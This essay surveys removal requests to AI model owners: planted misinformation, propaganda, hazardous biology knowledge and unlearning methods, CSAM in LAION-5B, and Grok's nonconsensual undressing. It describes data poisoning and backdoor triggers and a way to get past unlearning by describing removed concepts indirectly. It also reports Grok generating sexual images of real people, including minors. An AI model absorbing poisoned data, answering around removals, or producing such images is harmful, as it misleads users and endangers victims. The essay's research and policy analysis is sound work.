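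Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as having been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. He gave up mainly because of the cost. None of these five disputes had led to an award of damages by November 15, 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026).

The GDPR's accuracy duty suits someone like Holmen better than defamation law, because it does not depend on whether a reader believed the story. The defense that readers are skeptical of AI output may also weaken. Tedone doubts that courts will keep assuming this skepticism as AI becomes more accurate and more trusted.

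### Outdated facts

A model trained before an election may name the previous mayor as the current one. The owner should usually add the new fact and keep the old one, since people will still ask who was mayor in 2022. Connecting the model to a search engine often solves the problem without changing its parameters.

Removing all trace of a retracted paper from a model leaves the model unable to tell people about the retraction. In 2024, for example, *Nature* retracted an influential 2006 paper that linked memory loss in rats to a particular protein assembly. People will still come across the finding in older articles, and they need the model to tell them it was retracted.

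Removal may not work. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same 141 claims from 91 retracted papers, then used an unlearning method on one set. The score of OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters, fell from 88% to 45% on that set, but only from 85% to 78% on the other. Most of the forgetting was therefore specific to the questions used for unlearning rather than to the claims themselves.

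With another method, the forgetting did carry over in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its scores fell from 85% to 33% on the first set and from 76% to 13% on the second. But its score on a general knowledge test also dropped, from 65% to 51%.

### Falsehoods planted in training data

Some people publish falsehoods so that companies will collect them as training data. The manipulation itself justifies removing them. A model's owner can discard ten thousand copies of an article that one organization posted under invented bylines without first deciding whether every sentence in it is false. But the owner needs evidence of deception, because a campaign group that openly publishes its opinions is also trying to influence readers.

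The owner will rarely find every planted page. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) therefore defines corrective unlearning as undoing the effect of manipulated data when the owner has identified only some of it. Retraining without Keller's three pages meets her request, but if an owner finds only half of the planted pages and retrains without them, the new model learns the falsehood from the other half.

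Goel and colleagues tested this with a program that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They added a patch of white pixels to 500 of its 50,000 training images and labeled all 500 as the same class, so that the program would put any picture with the patch into that class. Retraining without the identified images did not help when they had found less than 80% of the 500. Roughly a hundred remaining images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to preserve the fault.

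One method worked when researchers had identified only 50 of the planted images. It weakens the parameters that matter much more for the planted images than for the rest of the data. But it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by about nine percentage points, and it failed completely when the researchers had swapped labels between cats and dogs. An alternative is to search for more of the planted data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a method that starts from as little as one affected example and traces the bad behavior back to the training records responsible, so that the owner can retrain without them.

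In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning false claims restores a language model's correct answers. Llama 3 8B initially answered 65.8% of their questions about 50 famous people correctly. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. In one version of the experiment, its accuracy fell to 45.7%.

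Running training in reverse on these passages lowered accuracy further, to 35.3%, because the model often replaced a planted answer with another wrong one. A method called negative preference optimization, which makes smaller updates as the planted text becomes less probable, raised accuracy to 63.4%. The method had no access to documents containing the correct answers, so the parameters must still have contained the original facts.

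This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable because the researchers had all the planted passages and the model had learned the truth before the falsehoods. When they corrupted its knowledge more broadly, by replacing common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five famous people, accuracy on those people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. The best method raised accuracy only to 32.4%.

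An owner that runs only general tests would probably miss planted misinformation. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) found in *Layer of Truth* that such misinformation could flip more than 55% of a model's answers on the targeted facts without degrading its overall performance.

### How often models repeat propaganda

Publishing large amounts of propaganda so that models will absorb it is called "LLM grooming". In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation claims about a third of the time. The chatbots' owners have since replaced the models tested.

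Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tested four smaller models on two narratives: that NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine, and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. The prompts were leading, such as a request to explain why NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade. Of 381 answers, 257 presented the narrative as the main explanation or an equally credible one, 90 mentioned it as one possibility, and 34 rejected it.

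These numbers measure how easily the models go along with a leading question, not how often ordinary users get propaganda. Makovska and Fletcher did not trace the answers to training data, so their results don't establish whether anyone planted the propaganda.

The researchers also tried to unlearn the narratives. On direct questions about NATO, the best versions of the models repeated the narrative about 74% less often, but nearly 14% of their answers were unusable. Some of the other answers were poor too. When asked why NATO's expansion forced Russia into the conflict, one model replied, "Russia said they were, but Ukraine wasn't joining, nor planned to."

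### Contested public claims

Suppose a health ministry asks a model's owner to remove the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. The evidence against the claim is strong, and belief in it has led some parents to refuse the vaccine. There are still good reasons to keep information about the claim in the model.

A model needs information about a false claim to recognize and rebut it. Fact-checkers, teachers and worried parents all ask about false claims, and they need to know where a claim came from and what is wrong with it. A model can reject a simple error it has not seen before, such as a wrong date, using the correct facts alone. But scientists carried out many of the studies of MMR and autism because of the claim that the vaccine causes autism, and their papers discuss it at length, so removing the claim thoroughly would also remove much of the evidence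 against it.

Official judgments of truth also change. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, but it stopped in May while investigations into the virus's origin continued. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although new research had not given it reason to. A model owner that removed everything the authorities called false might then have had to remove accurate information about vaccines.

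Correction is milder than removal, and an owner can easily revise it if new evidence appears. Floridi similarly argues that blocking takes fewer resources than deletion and is easier to reverse, and he warns that autocrats could use unlearning for censorship and propaganda.

Someone responsible for protecting patients or voters may object that a correction is useless to a voter who has already missed the election because a chatbot gave the wrong date. The harm from bad medical advice can be just as hard to undo. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A model that could rebut a falsehood may also fail to do so. Only 34 of Makovska and Fletcher's 381 answers rebutted the falsehood.

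This is a convincing argument against leaving such a model unchanged, but it does not justify deleting the claim. The harm comes from the model presenting the falsehood as true, and the owner can train it to stop doing that while keeping its ability to explain the claim. If people are in immediate danger, the owner can block answers on the topic and refer users to a doctor or an election office until the training works. Election dates are also easier to handle than most public disputes, because an official calendar settles them.

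### One claim handled in three ways

The model's owner could delete the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, correct it, or attribute it to the people who make it. A parent and a student would then get different answers.

| Approach | A parent asks whether the vaccine causes autism | A student asks why people came to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model treats the idea as unfamiliar and may guess wrong | The model cannot explain, or it invents an origin |
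| Correction | No. Large studies found no link, including one of more than 650,000 Danish children | Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link in 1998 after studying 12 children, and *The Lancet* retracted their paper in 2010 |
| Attribution | Wakefield and some campaigners claim a link, and most researchers reject it | The model describes what each side believes and why |

The parent needs the correction. Attribution alone could make a discredited claim look like one side of an open debate.

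Attribution is better suited to the claim that NATO's expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine. The model should correct factual errors about treaties and dates, but scholars disagree about how much NATO's expansion contributed to the war. A student who asks about the claim should learn who defends it and why, and why critics think it excuses Russia's decision to invade.

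## Requests about hazardous knowledge

Requests about hazardous knowledge concern information that is dangerous because it is true. A false recipe for a nerve agent, for example, would be of little use to a poisoner. The people who make these requests usually have no personal connection to the information. If a biosecurity researcher discovers that a model explains how to make a virus spread more easily, her request for removal depends on her evidence, as does any request based on a public danger.

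### Information hazards and dual-use knowledge

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* and means a risk from spreading true information. Several of Bostrom's categories help to sort removal requests. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, for example, was dangerous before anyone had a design. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts are dangerous, since this saves an attacker from having to search for them.

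A model's owner can search the training data for documents that contain a particular sequence. A general idea is much harder to remove, because it fits into one sentence and a capable model may work it out from other things it has learned. A public list of everything the owner removed would be an attention hazard, because attackers could use it to learn what to look for elsewhere. The owner could instead publish the categories and let outside experts inspect the full list in confidence.

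Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial work and serious harm. Someone who knows how a virus enters human cells can design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests formulas for new drugs. Such a model is meant partly to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires, and it may also reduce the expertise needed to design a poison. The model can't determine whether a molecule is safe for people, so drug companies run laboratory experiments and trials.

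### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP, and unlearning it with RMU

Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is difficult, partly because a realistic test would itself be hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", and the questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. One question, which a gene therapy student might also see in an exam, is which viral vector (a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

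The paper also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for "representation misdirection for unlearning". As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. RMU changes the parameters so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations while other text produces the same activations as before. It minimizes this quantity:

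loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being changed, at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's activations at the same layer. The direction u is random but fixed, and c sets how far the activations should move along it. The first term is small when hazardous text produces activations in that direction, regardless of the text's content. The second term is small when the model's activations on other text stay close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term.

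In a model with seven billion parameters, RMU reduced the score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing gives 25%). The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

These numbers are less informative than they look. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model can score well without knowing much biology. A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because RMU disrupts how the model processes hazardous text after the model has learned from it. Bogen and colleagues add that a multiple-choice test can't show what a model would do for a user who supplies their own information.

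### Filtering before training

Many researchers have since tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of models by filtering the training data. This is the first of the three modes of forgetting, "never knowing". Filtering can't change a model that already exists, so an owner who agrees to meet a removal request this way is promising to leave the knowledge out of the next model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To build a filter for the training data, they had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subjects that WMDP's biology questions cover. Any training document that contained at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which judged whether it was hazardous. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every such document, removing about one in twelve training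 documents. Even the version that used the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold. They describe their model only as medium-sized.

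Removing entire documents from training data also discards harmless text, such as the rest of an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions salmonella once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual words and phrases. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

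In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with up to three billion parameters. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein.

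| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Effect on the target | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest filter | Documents with two or more listed terms | Multiple-choice score fell from 43% to 35%, and score without visible options from 36% to 24% | MMLU score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents about weapons of mass destruction | WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop |
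| Rathi and Radford | Medical words and phrases | Scores on two medical exams fell almost to guessing | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | All viral proteins | Predictions about viral mutations became clearly worse | Almost no change for non-viral proteins |

Guessing scores about 25% on both tests that O'Brien and colleagues used. Their filter therefore removed all measurable knowledge on the test without visible options, but less than half of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at spotting likely answers, although the researchers had already discarded the questions that were easiest to guess. The loss of general knowledge was partly avoidable. When they used the classifier in the final stage of training, the MMLU score was 44.8%, almost the same as without a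 filter.

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33% reduction, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, and filtering lowered that to 5.8. They also found that the classifier that best recognized harmful documents written for the test made the filter useless when they added it as a second check on real training data.

Rathi and Radford report the strongest effect. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing power. Such broad removal would also expose patients to wrong answers, such as one filtered model's explanation that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

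The effect of filtering training data generally lasts longer than that of unlearning a finished model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that also suppressing the target during training makes the effect last even longer, but no method has made it permanent.

In the experiments that compared several model sizes, filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. That is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unresolved whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) likewise worry that a capable model might learn something dangerous from the few mislabeled documents that a classifier misses.

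Some model owners already filter their training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered an open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained that AI companies say very little about how they prepare their data. A researcher who requests a removal therefore often can't find out whether the owner has already tried it.

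### Where to draw the line

The biosecurity researcher could ask the owner to remove the protocol she found, the sequence data of dangerous viruses, or all knowledge of virology.

The protocol is the easiest of these to justify removing, because she can specify it precisely and few people have a legitimate use for it. Bogen and colleagues mention that an owner might remove a similarly narrow target, the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, because of its high potential for harm. But narrow removals may not work very well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from existing experiments that filtering out an entire field of science produces more lasting safeguards than filtering out a niche topic. A model that has lost one protocol may still be able to reconstruct it from general knowledge of laboratory methods.

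Removing a whole subject is more effective but much harder to defend. Bogen and colleagues use high school chemistry to show why. A student who has learned everything in the curriculum could derive formulas for toxic molecules, so an owner determined to prevent a model from doing the same would have to remove the entire curriculum. The model then couldn't help with homework, explain why people shouldn't mix bleach and ammonia, or check the dilution of a disinfectant. The public would gain little, because making a toxic substance takes materials, equipment and skill as well as a formula.

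Sequence data lie between these two cases and mainly concern specialized biological models. Developers have already excluded some of these data from the training of two such models. Evo 2's training data omit the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants), and ESM3-open's omit a large set of viral proteins.

In early 2026, a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* to replace such individual decisions with a common scale. Their "Biosecurity Data Levels" are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use to determine which precautions a microbe requires. Most biological data would remain open, and the strictest controls would apply only to the small part that could contribute most to a pandemic. This scale would make requests easier to judge, because the researcher could ask for the removal of everything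 above a certain level, and two experts could check whether they agree on what that includes.

The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues offers some evidence on how such grades might work, although they designed it as a test, not a policy. They sorted viral proteins into nested groups: all viruses, those that infect eukaryotes, those that infect humans, pathogens of concern, and influenza A. They then trained models without the wider groups and tested them on viruses from every group.

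Training the largest model without any viral proteins made its predictions about mutations much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed them for the influenza family. The unfiltered models had predicted best for retroviruses, so there was the most room for decline there. An owner who removed all viral data to prevent a dangerous flu strain would therefore have done more to hinder HIV research than to prevent the strain. The researchers did not train a model with only the data on pathogens of concern removed, so we can't infer the effect of doing that from this experiment.

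Given these cases, a reasonable rule is that a model's owner should accept a request to remove a protocol, or data about a few especially dangerous pathogens, if experts agree on which documents belong to the target and a test shows that the removal reduces the dangerous ability. If the reason given for removing a whole subject is that someone could derive something dangerous from it, the owner should refuse, because the same reason would apply to most of chemistry, biology and computer science.

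### The case against removal

People who protect others from these dangers need to understand them. Hospital laboratory staff have to recognize a dangerous virus, and a security engineer has to know how an attack works before fixing the weakness it exploits. Students need the same knowledge to do these jobs later. Defenders ask the model questions every day, although an attacker may need its help only once.

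Removal may also fail because users can put the missing facts back. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The owner removes the model's knowledge of tigers. A user can then describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask the model about it. To prevent this, the owner would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model would lose its knowledge of zebras.

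If a model's owner removes everything about bombs but keeps enough chemistry to answer essay questions, a user can still ask about explosives by describing a substance with the right properties, without using the word "bomb". This holds even for a model that never trained on material about bombs, so a better unlearning method would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that owners also need to filter what users ask and what the model answers.

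O'Brien and colleagues confirmed part of this. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstracts but poorly without them.

A third objection is that much hazardous knowledge is public. A determined person can find it in journals and textbooks, so removing it from one model may only inconvenience honest users. Refusing to discuss a public fact may even help a malicious user. Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a model rejects a request for a particular recipe, such a user learns that the recipe is worth pursuing, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

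Finally, filtering carries the same risk of censorship that Floridi sees in unlearning. *Position* (2026) adds that someone who manipulates public datasets can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### Novices and open-weight models

Defenders of removal reply that even when information is public, how much a model adds depends on the user. A trained virologist needs little help from a chatbot, but someone with a basic science education may have the relevant papers and still fail because they don't know which paper to trust or why their experiment isn't working. A model can answer those questions at any hour, as often as needed. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to make such weapons.

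This reply also weakens the argument from *UnUnlearning*. A user can restore a missing fact only if they know it or know what to look for, and novices often don't. O'Brien and colleagues argue similarly about search tools that if a model can answer only after someone finds the right document, that person could usually have read the document without the model. But Bogen and colleagues describe an exception, in which a user already has a recipe but doesn't understand it, and the model may explain the difficult step or supply one harmless-looking detail about a chemical reaction. Removing the recipe from the model would not prevent this.

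The researcher's request is therefore much stronger if she can show that the model helps novices. A good test would give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless task that requires similar skills. A high score on WMDP is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the model can answer questions about information an attacker might need.

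Removing hazardous knowledge is more urgent for open-weight models. The owner of a chatbot can add a filter on the day it receives a warning, but an owner that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies or control how people run them. If it removed too much knowledge, it can publish a more knowledgeable model later, but it can't correct having removed too little. Before publication, an owner should therefore accept weaker evidence of danger as grounds for removal than it would for a model it can still change.

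Removing hazardous knowledge from a new model prevents little harm if a comparable open-weight model already contains it, because an attacker will use whichever model is most helpful. The owner should therefore compare its model with what people can already download, and count only the danger it adds. This reasoning can become an excuse, because each owner can point to the others' models to justify removing nothing. It is most convincing when a model at least as capable is already public, and least convincing when the new model would be the best one available.

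### A worked comparison

An owner who acts on the harm view should remove something if the expected harm this prevents is greater than the benefit that users lose:

reduction in the chance of an attack × damage from an attack > benefit lost

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a serious biological attack would cause $200 billion in damage. Removing one protocol for making a virus more transmissible would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by 2 in 100,000. The reduction is small because an attacker might reconstruct the protocol or choose another method. The removal would cost $25,000 for each of 40 laboratories that study transmission. Removing all of virology would reduce the chance by 5 in 100,000, but 300,000 students, doctors and researchers would each lose help worth $200 a year.

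| Invented yearly figures | One protocol | All of virology |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of an attack | 2 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $4 million | $10 million |
| Benefit lost | $1 million | $60 million |
| Net result | $3 million gained | $50 million lost |

The owner should remove the protocol and keep the rest of the model's virology knowledge. Once the protocol is gone, removing the rest would prevent another $6 million in expected harm but cost users another $59 million. To see this, the owner should compare the broad removal with the narrow one as well as with doing nothing.

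The answer depends heavily on the damage. If an attack started a pandemic that cost $5 trillion, removing all of virology would prevent $250 million in expected harm a year, far more than the $60 million that users would lose. People who worry most about catastrophes often reason this way, but this calculation leaves out natural pandemics, which virologists help to stop. If the yearly chance of a natural pandemic of the same size is 2%, and removing virology from the model would make the damage 0.2% worse, the removal would cost another $200 million a year. The total loss of $260 million would again be greater than the harm prevented. Assuming a larger pandemic therefore also raises the value of the knowledge that protects people from one.

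Real owners don't know these probabilities, and their estimates could easily be off by a factor of ten. The comparison is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter. Removing the narrow protocol would break even if the reduction in risk were only a quarter of the estimate. A request to remove all of virology passes only if the danger is very large and the knowledge contributes almost nothing to defense.

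### Trusted access for vetted users

Much of the benefit lost through removal would have gone to people the model's owner could identify, such as the staff of a vaccine laboratory. Under trusted access, the owner gives these people a version of the model with the hazardous knowledge and everyone else a version without it. This follows the computer security principle of least privilege, under which people get only the permissions they need for their work. For example, a bank's security team would have access to knowledge about cyberattacks but not advanced virology.

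Training a separate model for each group of users would let a developer control who has access to hazardous knowledge, but it is too expensive for the largest models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper method called GRAM. They add small modules to each layer of a model, one for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, the text always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. Most of the specialized knowledge therefore collects in the module. The owner can later switch the module off for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. With four modules, the owner can configure the model from one training run in 16 ways.

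Tests of GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a subject's module had about the same effect as never training on that subject. As the models grew, the loss on the removed subjects increased, while the loss on the others stayed small.

In an earlier test, researchers sorted children's stories by topic and trained a model without any of the stories about deadlines. It still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 61%. Stories about deadlines use mostly the same words and sentences as other stories, so a model learns a lot about them even when they are left out. Virology overlaps with the rest of biology in a similar way.

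According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never use it. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic also warns that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement that uses a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still work with hazardous documents someone gives it. An owner could keep the hazardous material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. The owner could then correct the database or withdraw someone's access without changing any parameters. This works only while the owner is the one running the model. The owner of an open-weight model could publish a version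 without the hazardous knowledge and offer the full version through its own service.

Trusted access can change the result of the worked comparison. If vetted users regained $55 million of the $60 million that removing virology would cost, the remaining $5 million loss would be smaller than the $10 million in expected harm prevented. This assumes the vetting costs little and keeps attackers out. A laboratory employee can misuse legitimate access, and an outsider can steal a password, so the owner should also keep records of how people use the full version.

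People who have good reasons to want hazardous knowledge but no institution to vouch for them are the most likely to lose access. A well-funded laboratory can easily complete an application, while a student, an independent security researcher or a doctor in a small clinic may not qualify. The model's owner can reduce this unfairness by restricting as little as possible. Everything in an ordinary virology textbook should stay in the public version, and the application process should accept a supervisor's letter or a record of published work in place of a famous employer.

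## Requests to remove a behavior: sexual images, imitation of real people, bias

People who object to a model's behavior often can't identify anything as specific as the biosecurity researcher's protocol, which the model's owner could search for in the training documents. A chatbot may undress a woman in a photograph, answer in an actor's voice or rank female applicants below male ones, and it may have learned to do so from millions of individually harmless records.

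In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) classify behaviors as removal targets with no direct connection to particular training data. Bogen and colleagues explain that an owner can remove individual pieces of data before training, but can't use this method to remove a pattern the model has learned from many of them. The owner has to ask whether any of the records should be removed for their own sake, and then deal with the behavior separately.

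### The abuse images in LAION-5B

Some records should be removed regardless of how they affect the model's behavior. Most countries make it a crime even to possess child sexual abuse material, so an owner who finds it in a dataset has no reason to consider keeping it.

LAION-5B, published by the German nonprofit LAION, is an index of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported that the links included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, outside experts confirmed 1,008 of 3,226 suspected cases. The confirmed cases make up about one link in 5.8 million.

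Thiel's team found the links without looking at any abuse images. They mainly used hashes, short fingerprints that a program calculates from image files, and compared them with those of images that child protection organizations had already identified. The researchers then reported the links to the organizations that handle such reports in the United States and Canada, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

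LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It compared the index with more than 16 million hashes from its partners and removed 2,236 matching links (LAION, 2024). LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only known material, since hash lists contain only images that someone has already reported. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that an automatic classifier and a list of suspicious keywords had flagged.

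Other people still had copies of the old index. Publishing the 2,236 links would have helped them clean their copies, but it would also have shown abusers where to find the illegal material. LAION instead told people with copies to delete every link missing from the new version, which hides the illegal links among tens of millions of harmless ones.

Cleaning the index did not change existing models. The Stanford report recommended that the owners of generators trained on LAION-5B withdraw them where feasible, and PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) mentions that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face. By then many people had their own copies. An official at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said "We can't take that back" in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal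 pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

A request to remove sexual images of children easily passes all five questions. The children in them have a claim, the public has an interest, anyone may report them, hashes identify them exactly, and nobody has a legitimate use for them in training. Filtering the model's output isn't enough, because the owner isn't allowed to keep the images. That ban also rules out the usual forms of approximate unlearning, which need the forget set to train against it. The owner should delete the images, report them, and retrain or withdraw the model. Users of an old image generator lose little when it is withdrawn if they can switch to a newer one.

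### How harmless pictures combine

Bogen and colleagues name child sexual abuse material as a case in which removing data may be necessary but not sufficient. A model trained on pictures of elephants and purple things can draw a purple elephant, even if its training data contained no such picture. Similarly, O'Brien and Hadero report that researchers had long assumed image generators produced abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. A model trained on a version of LAION-5B with all abuse images removed could still do this.

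An owner could try to prevent a model from generating sexual images of children by removing either pictures of children or sexual images from its training data. Some policymakers have proposed removing the pictures of children. A study led by Ana-Maria Cretu, described by Koltermann (2026), tested this idea in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. The researchers evaluated more than twenty automatic methods for detecting children in pictures, which found about 94% of the pictures that contained children. At that rate, a filter would miss about 6 million pictures in a dataset with 100 million pictures of children.

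The researchers then trained image generators from scratch with and without the filter and measured how hard it was to generate a picture of a child wearing glasses. This was a lawful stand-in for the criminal combination, which researchers can't try to generate. With the filtered models, a user needed at most about ten more attempts. The filter also changed pictures unrelated to abuse. When the researchers asked for a "mother", the babies disappeared and the women looked older.

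For a general image generator, removing pornography is a better choice than removing pictures of children. Families, teachers and illustrators of children's books need pictures of children, while few people would miss explicit images. However, an overly strict filter can also discard harmless pictures of adults, as it did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Removing pornography matters most for open-weight models. Someone can still train these models further on explicit images, so hosting sites also need to remove altered versions that people use for abuse.

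A company that runs the model itself can also check prompts and pictures, report users who try to generate prohibited images, and train the model to refuse. The answers to the five questions therefore support removing the illegal records and changing the behavior.

### Grok and sexual images of real people

Adults may lawfully make and view sexual images of themselves, so the wrong here is the lack of consent. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year and found that over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those images were of women. Many victims were children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,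 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of about 23,000 sexualized images of minors.

*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom appeared in abuse images that someone had made from her yearbook and homecoming photos. Removing the victims' pictures from Grok's training data would not have protected them, because users supplied the photographs. To make such images, a model needs only a general ability to edit pictures of bodies, which people also use to try on clothes or plan an operation.

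The remedy therefore has to restrict what the model does for users. In January 2026, X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only in places where such edits are illegal, according to Crowell's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. This limit is hard to defend because a picture made in one country can reach the victim's colleagues in another within minutes. Google may confine its removals of links to the EU partly because countries balance privacy and access to information differently, but almost nobody loses information when a model refuses to undress a stranger.

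The block also seems to have been incomplete. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found such images on Grok. In July, Grok's developer, xAI, sued a man who had used it to sexualize pictures of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Suing users may deter some of them, but it comes after the harm and is a poor substitute for safeguards when thousands of people are doing the same thing.

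Victims can also seek removal of the images themselves. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove intimate images published without consent. This helps with each image, but the model can still generate more.

### What regulators demand

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition has applied since December 2, 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

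The ban covers systems that a company intends for this purpose, such as "nudification" apps, and general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards against it. Lawmakers list cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters and ways for people to report abuse as possible safeguards, and expect them to match the state of the art. They state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. An owner can therefore comply without proving that the ability has been removed from the model's parameters, as long as the safeguards work in practice.

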